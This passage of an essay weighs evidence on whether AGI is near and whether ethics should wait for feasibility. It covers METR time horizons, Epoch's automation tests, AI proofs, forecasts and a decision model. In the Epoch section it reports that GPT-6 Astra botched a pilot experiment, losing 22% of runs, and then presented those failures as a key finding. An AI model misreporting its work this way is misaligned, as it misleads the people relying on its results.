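OpenAI's own charter therefore gives its president little support. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra comes closer to the autonomy the charter requires than OpenAI's earlier models did. On OSWorld 2.0, it succeeded more often than its predecessor and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But a score of 59.3% on office tasks does not show whether Astra outperforms people. To find out, somebody would have to give paid professionals the same tasks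 and compare the quality and cost of their work with Astra's.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is much easier to claim. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this refers to and what the systems must be smarter at. Unless those questions are answered, no result could show that the claim is wrong.

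The scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023) also helps show how far apart the commentators are. Agüera y Arcas's verdict matches the Emerging level, while Marcus's bet requires some performances near the top of the human range. *Levels of AGI* requires a comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, but Astra's advantage in the ARC games was over ordinary members of the public.

### The verbal dispute and the testable one

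Avoiding a disputed word can show how much of a disagreement is about the word itself. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel might agree about everything Astra can and cannot do. They would still differ over whether breadth without creativity deserves a special name, and no experiment could settle that. The choice between the 50th percentile and the 99th is also a decision about language, although it can have large consequences when a contract or law uses the term.

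Some objections contain both kinds of disagreement. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses people who announce AGI of confusing "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" with intelligence. If an approximation did as well as a person on every task, old or new, calling it unintelligent would give researchers no prediction to test. But when Astra came out, Marcus also predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best results on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Researchers can test that by giving a model both kinds of task and having experts grade the results without knowing who or what produced them.

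Walsh made a simpler prediction, that people will discover trivial tasks an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Bach's complaint is testable too, since researchers can measure how much data and computing power a system needs to learn a skill. Goertzel's complaint is harder to test until he describes a piece of work that would show the spark he says is missing.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is probably the most important testable issue. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience. Forrester makes a similar point about Astra's success in the ARC games, where the learning "dies with the run". An employee who solves a difficult problem on Monday is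 usually better at similar problems on Tuesday, whereas Astra starts again unless it has access to a record of Monday's work.

Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes is a matter of "details", as long as it learns from people and adapts to what they need. Notes have already worked better than he thought reasonable. His view is plausible, since people also rely on diaries and manuals. But a surgeon cannot write down everything she has learned through practice, and a model's notes may also leave out skills that are hard to describe.

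A trial could test whether notes are enough for a model to keep learning on the job. An insurance company might have a model and a new employee handle claims for six months under internal rules that appear in no training data. Both could keep whatever notes they liked. If notes are enough, the model's weekly error rate should keep falling about as fast as the employee's. If they are not, it should level off early because the notes become too long to use well or omit what matters.

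On ARC, Astra scored much lower with only its written notes than when it also kept its earlier reasoning, so the notes must have left out something useful even within a single game. This counts against the idea that plain notes are sufficient, but not against Brockman's broader view, because the adapter did not change Astra's weights either. None of the games lasted for months, which is how long people often take to become good at a job.

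## What measurements, surveys and forecasts show about feasibility

How fast models like Astra are improving matters, whatever we call them. People who argue about this usually cite a chart by METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure because it was hard to tell what benchmark scores meant for real work.

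### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. It then gives a model six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve can take the form

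*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals 1/4. If *β* is 1, that length is a quarter of *h*.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. It does not mean that a model can do half of all ten-hour jobs, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because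 a thousand people could do one each.

METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold before. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

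### How solid the trend is

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. Such an error would not affect the growth rate, because it would multiply every model's horizon by the same number.

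An error that varied with task length would affect the estimated growth rate. For example, METR may have happened to give its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be less impressed by some of the early progress, but not by the progress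 since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that unreliability is these models' main weakness. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, is much shorter when the bar is higher. Marcus puts it at about 16 hours at 50% success, and a chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about 4 hours at 80%. Those two values fit a curve with *β* = 1. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be just under ten minutes (16/99 of an hour).

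METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, so the ten-minute figure is only an illustration. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates so far, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Marcus's objection therefore affects estimates of when a model could reliably do a day's work, but it gives no reason to think this will never happen.

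### From test tasks to working researchers

A harder objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no cooperation or competition, and that few of them penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR accepts much of this. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program score it. The people it timed were also new to each task. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knew the code might finish up to ten times faster.

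OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks that their own researchers give to AI. From these, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an increase he made to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks would have put these task lengths 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He concludes that the famous benchmark charts badly overstate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving.

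He is right about the level, but the growth depends on the standard of reliability chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks of two lengths. The lower half of this table applies METR's curve to those rates, taking 3 and 6 hours as the typical lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
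| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it is far below the task lengths OpenAI reported, but it is close to Naam's 16 minutes.

If this is correct, models have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the software that runs its models for users. A model can fail a ten-minute task if the task depends on something that nobody wrote down.

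### Work that only people can grade

METR's November update also included tasks that required judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, the research group whose work on computing power Shah and colleagues used, found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration across several measures. The three that had sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error.

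Epoch has also tried to automate its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Its researchers and designers chose tasks they do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and marked AI's work against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. In October 2026, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

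A score of 65% does not mean a model has done two thirds of the job, because the points may have come from the easier parts. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Relying on that result would have been worse than having no result, and someone who knew enough to catch the mistake would have had to check the whole experiment.

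A month later Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's combined benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

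These tasks come from one small organisation, and research and design may be harder to automate than much office work. The score of zero is also partly a result of how Epoch picks the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that AI masters, only tasks that AI fails will remain. The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is better evidence, because it shows how poorly those benchmarks can predict performance on this kind of work.

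### The new proofs

Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 looked very different. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the function

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself does not converge. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. This matters because the zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis keeps the primes as close to their expected frequency as they could be.

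The first version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, was 17.4 million lines long. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. The proof followed OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem in September and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Google has since produced its own proofs.

These results are the best evidence against the idea that models can only recombine answers in their training data. People had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without finding a proof, so no training data contained one. Even if the model combined known techniques, human mathematicians mostly do that too.

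The proofs say much less about reliability, because in mathematics a system can fail almost every time and still succeed. If each attempt has a chance *q* of producing a correct proof, and a checker rejects every wrong one, the chance that *N* independent attempts produce at least one proof is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If the chance *q* that an attempt is right is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts is right is more than 99%. Without a checker, somebody has 5,000 confidently stated answers, of which about five are right, and no quick way to find them. Most professional work is closer to the situation without a checker. A company cannot try 5,000 reorganisations and keep the one that worked, and Epoch cannot run a program to find out whether a research plan is worthwhile.

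This explains how the same generation of models could answer a question that no mathematician had been able to answer and also fail to plan a small experiment. It also suggests that progress should come next in work where someone can build an accurate check that is easy to run. One of the main disagreements between believers and sceptics is how much work that includes.

### What leaked answers can and cannot explain

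Landgrebe and Smith think that flawed tests undermine the case for rapid progress in general. Their main example is OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, on which leading models had scored nearly 80%. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked problems that models found hard. If the tests for those 82 problems mostly rejected correct repairs, a perfect programmer would have scored not much above the best models, so the benchmark could no longer measure progress.

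The audit also found signs of contamination. SWE-bench Pro, a later test, uses code from private companies to avoid contamination. Leading models first scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the difference. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

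Contamination cannot explain the new proofs, and it probably doesn't explain the rise in OpenAI's research figures, because those come from the company's own work. It also cannot explain why models failed Epoch's test, because leaked answers raise scores. If any of that test's answers did leak, the models are even worse at the work than they seem. The same reasoning applies to the tests of AI that METR's staff rejected.

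METR's time horizons are more exposed to distortion. METR keeps some tasks private and added new ones in November, so leaks are unlikely to have produced a trend lasting seven years. A more likely distortion is that developers train their models heavily on programming tasks that resemble METR's. The models do acquire the skill, so this is not contamination, but their horizons on such tasks may grow faster than their abilities elsewhere. METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have one of only a few minutes in another field.

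### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

People who argue that experts doubt AGI usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A panel convened by the association's president published it in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. The 475 respondents were not a random sample of the field. Most were academics, and few worked for companies that train frontier models.

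The 76% who doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI were judging the approaches of early 2025. Developers had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and the agents that worked on Navier-Stokes did not yet exist. A researcher who answered "very unlikely" then could now expect AGI by 2030 without contradiction, because they think developers have since found some of what was missing.

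The other answers show that many respondents doubted the method without opposing the goal. Although 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, about 70% opposed halting AGI research until researchers could fully control such systems. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and a halt, at least 46% of them both doubted that scaling would produce AGI and opposed a halt. Their position differs from that of van Rooij and colleagues, who think the project is hopeless, and from that of MIRI, which wants it stopped.

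The association does not appear to have repeated the survey, so it is a good record of what researchers thought before the results of 2026 but not of what they think now. Citing the 76% as current opinion assumes that researchers' views did not change after those results, which include a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How well forecasters have done

Some forecasts are now old enough to check. The leaders of the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Naam, AI in that scenario can by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it can complete tasks that take them more than a year. In November, METR reported a figure of 27 hours, far short of the months in the scenario.

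The scenario was further off for real research, where Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of task AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that it included a warning that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was already much too conservative. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November are close to her original forecast. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison is loose, and a month of the year remains. Her forecast and *AI 2027* both concerned software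 tasks, so neither shows much about how well anyone can predict AI's progress in other work.

The latest revisions followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. This surprised even close observers. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed research up by only 15% to 30% this year, according to Zvi. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now writes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also quotes Cotra on evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

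Others have changed their forecasts less. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by itself in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. Zvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also asks why these people needed METR's report, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration for months.

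If several forecasters became alarmed because of the same report, their alarm should count as one piece of evidence. Most of them also cannot see the evidence behind that report. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. If they are right, progress could slow again when spending growth slows.

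### What would change a sceptic's or a believer's mind

None of this evidence bears on whether AGI is logically possible, and little of it bears on whether physics permits it. A model's failure at planning research, for example, doesn't show that a law of nature prevents machines from doing it. The arguments that nobody could ever build AGI depend mainly on their own premises, although each new proof removes one more example of something machines supposedly could not do.

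The proofs, Epoch's test and OpenAI's research figures are evidence about whether current methods can lead to AGI. Together they make a strong case that these methods can produce original work where a computer can check the result, but they leave open whether the methods will do as well where it cannot. The time horizons and forecasts are evidence about how soon AGI might come. The time horizons are good evidence that the next two years will bring large gains in software and mathematics, but we can use them to estimate a date for AGI only by assuming that those gains will spread to everything else.

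That belief leads to predictions that can be checked within a year. If METR's trend continues, the longest horizon will be about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. If reliability in real research grew just as fast, the 80% horizon at OpenAI would rise from Naam's 16 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes. At the much slower rate implied by the company's figures for March to October, it would reach only about 25 minutes. Sceptics who say that benchmark gains do not carry over to real work should change their minds if the result is near 2 hours 40 minutes, as should believers who expect AI research to run itself by November 2027 if it is near 25 minutes.

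Judgement has to be tested separately, because a model could become reliable at routine work and still have nothing useful to propose. METR could again ask models to design tests of AI, without telling its staff which designs came from models and which from people. If the staff chose to use several of the models' designs, it would be hard to argue that current methods work only where a computer marks the answers. The equivalent in mathematics would be a model that posed a new question or invented a new concept that mathematicians then chose to spend years on. Solving another famous problem would do less to persuade sceptics, because they have already seen a model do that.

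## Whether feasibility must be settled before responsibility

Nobody can run those tests before late 2027, but companies and governments have to decide now how much to spend on safeguards and whether to allow the work. Some philosophers think ethical debate about a technology should wait for good evidence that anyone can build it. Others think waiting is irresponsible when the possible harm is great enough. In this dispute, "feasible" usually means that AGI will arrive soon enough to plan for, which is a stronger claim than saying it is physically possible.

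### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a well-known case for asking about feasibility first, though his main subject was nanotechnology. Ethicists were then debating whether people would have a right to mind-expanding brain implants, and whether thought-reading machines would invade privacy. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that such debates start from a possibility and then come to treat it as a fact.

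Nordmann gives the example that if doctors could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. The question is fair as a hypothetical, but it easily turns into the accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research will work. People can make the same mistake about AGI. Supporters can go from "if AGI could cure most diseases, patients would die because of a delay" to "anyone who wants a slowdown is killing patients". Opponents can drop the "if" too, and Nordmann criticises them equally, because an outraged critic also makes an imagined technology seem real.

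Nordmann was especially suspicious of extrapolating trends. Paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes of one workshop, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. He objected that controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) makes the related point about neuroscience that people who are accelerating cannot conclude that they will soon arrive unless they know how far they have to go. This also applies to anyone who uses METR's time horizons to predict when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows how long a time horizon on software tasks would have to be to amount to general ability.

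Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed mind-reading, doctors were already treating tremors and severe depression by stimulating the brain, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He contrasts such speculation with the response to global warming, where nobody called for an ethics of life under water. People first made sure the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it.

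Nordmann applied the argument to AI as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility that someone will build it. Nordmann took this to mean that we should take seriously whatever we cannot prove impossible, and accused Bostrom of treating two uncertain outcomes as equally likely. Bostrom's conclusion was more modest. Still, he gave no reason in that passage to think human-level AI likely enough to matter, and many things that nobody should prepare for are also not certainly impossible. Human-level AI by 2050 looks much more likely after the results of 2026, but Bostrom did not have that evidence when he wrote.

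### How other ethicists answered

Several ethicists defended speculation. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, quote the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought that even a remote possibility merits attention if it would be disruptive enough, and that a false alarm does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the opportunity cost, meaning whatever the same people could have done instead. They also want somebody to check the quality of promises about new technology, because few people currently have an incentive to.

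A better answer to Nordmann is that whether a problem is worth working on depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how much early work can reduce it. Engineers in some cities design hospitals to survive an earthquake that will probably not happen while the building stands. They know much more about earthquakes than anyone knows about AGI, but the example shows that preparing for a harm can make sense even when it is unlikely.

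Speculation can be useful even if the imagined future never comes. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can help people see an issue differently, and notice values and raise questions that they would otherwise miss. Nordmann partly agrees. He is happy for philosophers to learn about human nature from improbable stories, as long as they do not start to believe the stories.

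Nordmann's own test also gives a different result for AGI now than it might have in 2007. He says that people can recognise a reasonable scenario by checking whether it provides a rationale for research that somebody is funding today, without judging how plausible it is. Companies now raise and spend enormous sums to build AGI, so AGI passes. He would still want critics to ask why anyone should accept the companies' promise, much as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do, rather than what life will be like once the companies have kept it.

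### The case for acting before the evidence is in

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when forecasts conflict about a technology that could do enormous harm, people should give more weight to the bad ones. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his central rule, that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", and his name for the method, a "heuristics of fear". Jonas thought people discover what they need to protect by imagining its loss. He allowed a leader to risk everything to escape destruction, but not to make life better. His exception therefore covers people who want AGI because they think humanity will perish without it, but not those who want it for prosperity.

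His rule is hard to apply when both options have a bad prognosis. MIRI fears extinction if companies continue, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear what a few companies or governments would do if drastic controls left only them with powerful AI. Choosing between these dangers requires some idea of how likely each is, which brings back the question of feasibility.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a more practical reason not to wait. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the dilemma he described in 1980. While a technology is new, people could control it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people build the technology, use it widely and make it part of social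 and economic life. If regulators wait for proof that AGI is feasible, it may therefore arrive when regulation is hardest, perhaps from the first working system.

The dilemma does not show that governments should act early, because early rules may be mistaken, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma. In response, Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He recommended keeping several technologies available and, when nobody knows what a mistake would cost, choosing the option with low fixed costs. He was wary of technologies such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which come in large units, need a great deal of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure, a description that also fits frontier AI well.

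*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions some of the dilemma's assumptions, including those about timing and knowledge. AI gives this criticism some support. During a test, OpenAI learned a good deal about how its agents can fail from the attack on Hugging Face. Developers who test early and publish what they find can shorten the period in which control is easy but nobody knows what to control. They cannot do this for a harm that first appears at a level of ability nobody has reached.

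Stuart Russell argues against waiting with an example from physics. In a reply to Lanier's essay, he recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated fission in uranium, and had "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. Russell concludes that a convincing argument that AI has a more than infinitesimal chance of causing disaster is enough, and that nobody has to prove it will.

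Rutherford's mistake shows that an expert's confident denial cannot bring the probability close to zero, though it does not show that other experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Herbert Simon's forecast about human jobs was just as wrong in the other direction. People can also take precautions before feasibility is settled. Szilard patented his idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, years before anyone knew whether a chain reaction was possible. The first reactor did not run until December 1942. He would have lost almost nothing if Rutherford had been right.

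### A simple decision model

The arguments so far depend on how the cost of preparing compares with the harm it might prevent, and a small model can make that comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives within the planning period. If nobody has prepared, its arrival causes a loss *L*. Preparation costs *C* whether or not AGI arrives, and prevents a share *r* of the loss if it does. *L* is an average over better and worse outcomes, so a loss of 1,000 could stand for a one-in-ten chance of losing 10,000.

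Without preparation the expected loss is *pL*. With preparation it is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

*p* · *r* · *L* > *C*

which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*rL*). Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and *r* is 0.2, so that preparation averts 200 if AGI comes. These numbers are illustrations in arbitrary units, not estimates. If preparation costs 2, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. If it costs 50, *p* has to be above 25%. A cheap programme might consist of research on monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities, and an expensive one might reorganise a whole industry.

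The editors who defended speculation were assuming a small *C*. Nordmann and Rip can answer that a programme with a budget of 2 really costs 50 if it takes people away from other work worth 48. In the model, people who drop the "if" make the mistake of treating *p* as 1. Spending 50 to avert a loss of 200 is worthwhile if *p* is 1, but if *p* is 10%, the expected saving is only 20.

Some preparation is useful even if AGI never arrives. If *G* is the value of those other benefits, the condition becomes

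*p* · *r* · *L* > *C* − *G*

and once *G* is greater than *C*, preparation is worthwhile however unlikely AGI is. These are the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret". Lanier gives an example with cheap drones that can find and kill people. Whether terrorists or an AI system directs them, he argues, society has to stop the drones from spreading, and it can start without knowing whether such an AI is possible.

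*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument that goes further. According to this argument, AI can threaten human existence only because of human frailty, and people have other good reasons to reduce the relevant frailties, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about AGI. That conclusion doesn't follow, because measures people would take anyway may avert much less of the loss than measures designed for AGI. Suppose ordinary measures avert 5% of the loss, and special measures costing 2 would avert another 15%, or 150. The special measures are still worthwhile if *p* is above about 1.3%.

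### When the answer would change the choice

People have to settle feasibility first only when the answer would change what they do. If preparation costs 2, someone who puts *p* at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% should both prepare, and they can leave their disagreement for later. If it costs 50, only the second should prepare, so the two have a good reason to find out who is right.

The model can also be used to calculate the value of knowing in advance whether AGI is coming. Suppose that *p* is 20% and that somebody could find out for certain. With the cheap programme, they would have prepared anyway, so knowing saves them the cost of 2 in the 80% of cases where AGI does not come, an average saving of 1.6. With the expensive programme, they would not have prepared. Knowing lets them spend 50 to avert a loss of 200 in the 20% of cases where AGI does come, an average gain of 30. In this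 example, research on feasibility is worth almost twenty times as much when preparation is expensive.

But the answer has to come while there is still time to use it, and Collingridge gives us reason to doubt that it will. If waiting cut the share of the harm that preparation could avert from 20% to 5%, a programme costing 50 would only break even, although everyone would by then know that AGI was coming.

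Under this model, an argument that AGI is impossible must be very convincing to justify rejecting even the cheap programme. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is sound, and would give AGI a 30% chance if it were not. Her *p* is then 3%, which is low enough to reject the expensive programme but not the cheap one. To reject both, she would have to be about 97% sure that the argument is sound. Few arguments in philosophy deserve that much confidence, and this one faces serious objections.

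*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and on the eve of the launch they argued for hours for a delay. The company's managers at first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Waiting for warmer weather would have done very little harm by comparison. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, so the engineers' estimate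 was far closer, even though they had no large trials to rely on.

Price concludes that the burden of proof lies mainly with people who want to set the risk from AI aside. Nordmann thinks almost the opposite, and compared Bostrom's way of arguing to that of creationists, who treat creationism as evolution's equal unless biologists can prove evolution beyond doubt. The two philosophers would disagree less if they specified what they wanted people to do. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because punishing an innocent person is worse. The same hospital would need much better evidence before it opened a patient's chest. Similarly, modest evidence that AGI might come is enough to justify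 paying for tests and monitoring, but a law that could send people to prison for 20 years, like the one Sanders and Casar proposed, needs a good deal more.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

The model can be abused by choosing a huge value for *L*, since nothing limits its size. As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/(*rL*) shrinks towards zero. If *L* were a trillion instead of a thousand, the cheap programme would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a hundred billion. Nobody would then need to ask whether AGI was feasible, but the same reasoning could justify almost anything.

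Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a stranger who demands money and threatens an astronomical punishment if the victim refuses. The victim is almost certain the stranger is bluffing, but the punishment is so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. A victim who minimises expected losses therefore has to pay.

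*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) finds a similar structure in an argument of Bostrom's about human extinction. He estimated that future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that he is right, and that some project reduces the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

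and no hospital or famine relief could compete with that. *Exceeding Expectations* notes that even hardened utilitarians may find this kind of conclusion troubling.

The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at around 10%, and denies that he is making an argument like Pascal's. Price answers the objection in the same way. Christiano estimates a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years, a higher figure over a much shorter period. These estimates are subjective, but they are well above the range where Pascal's mugging becomes a problem. They don't help justify a particular small grant, though, because one grant might reduce the risk by only a trillionth.

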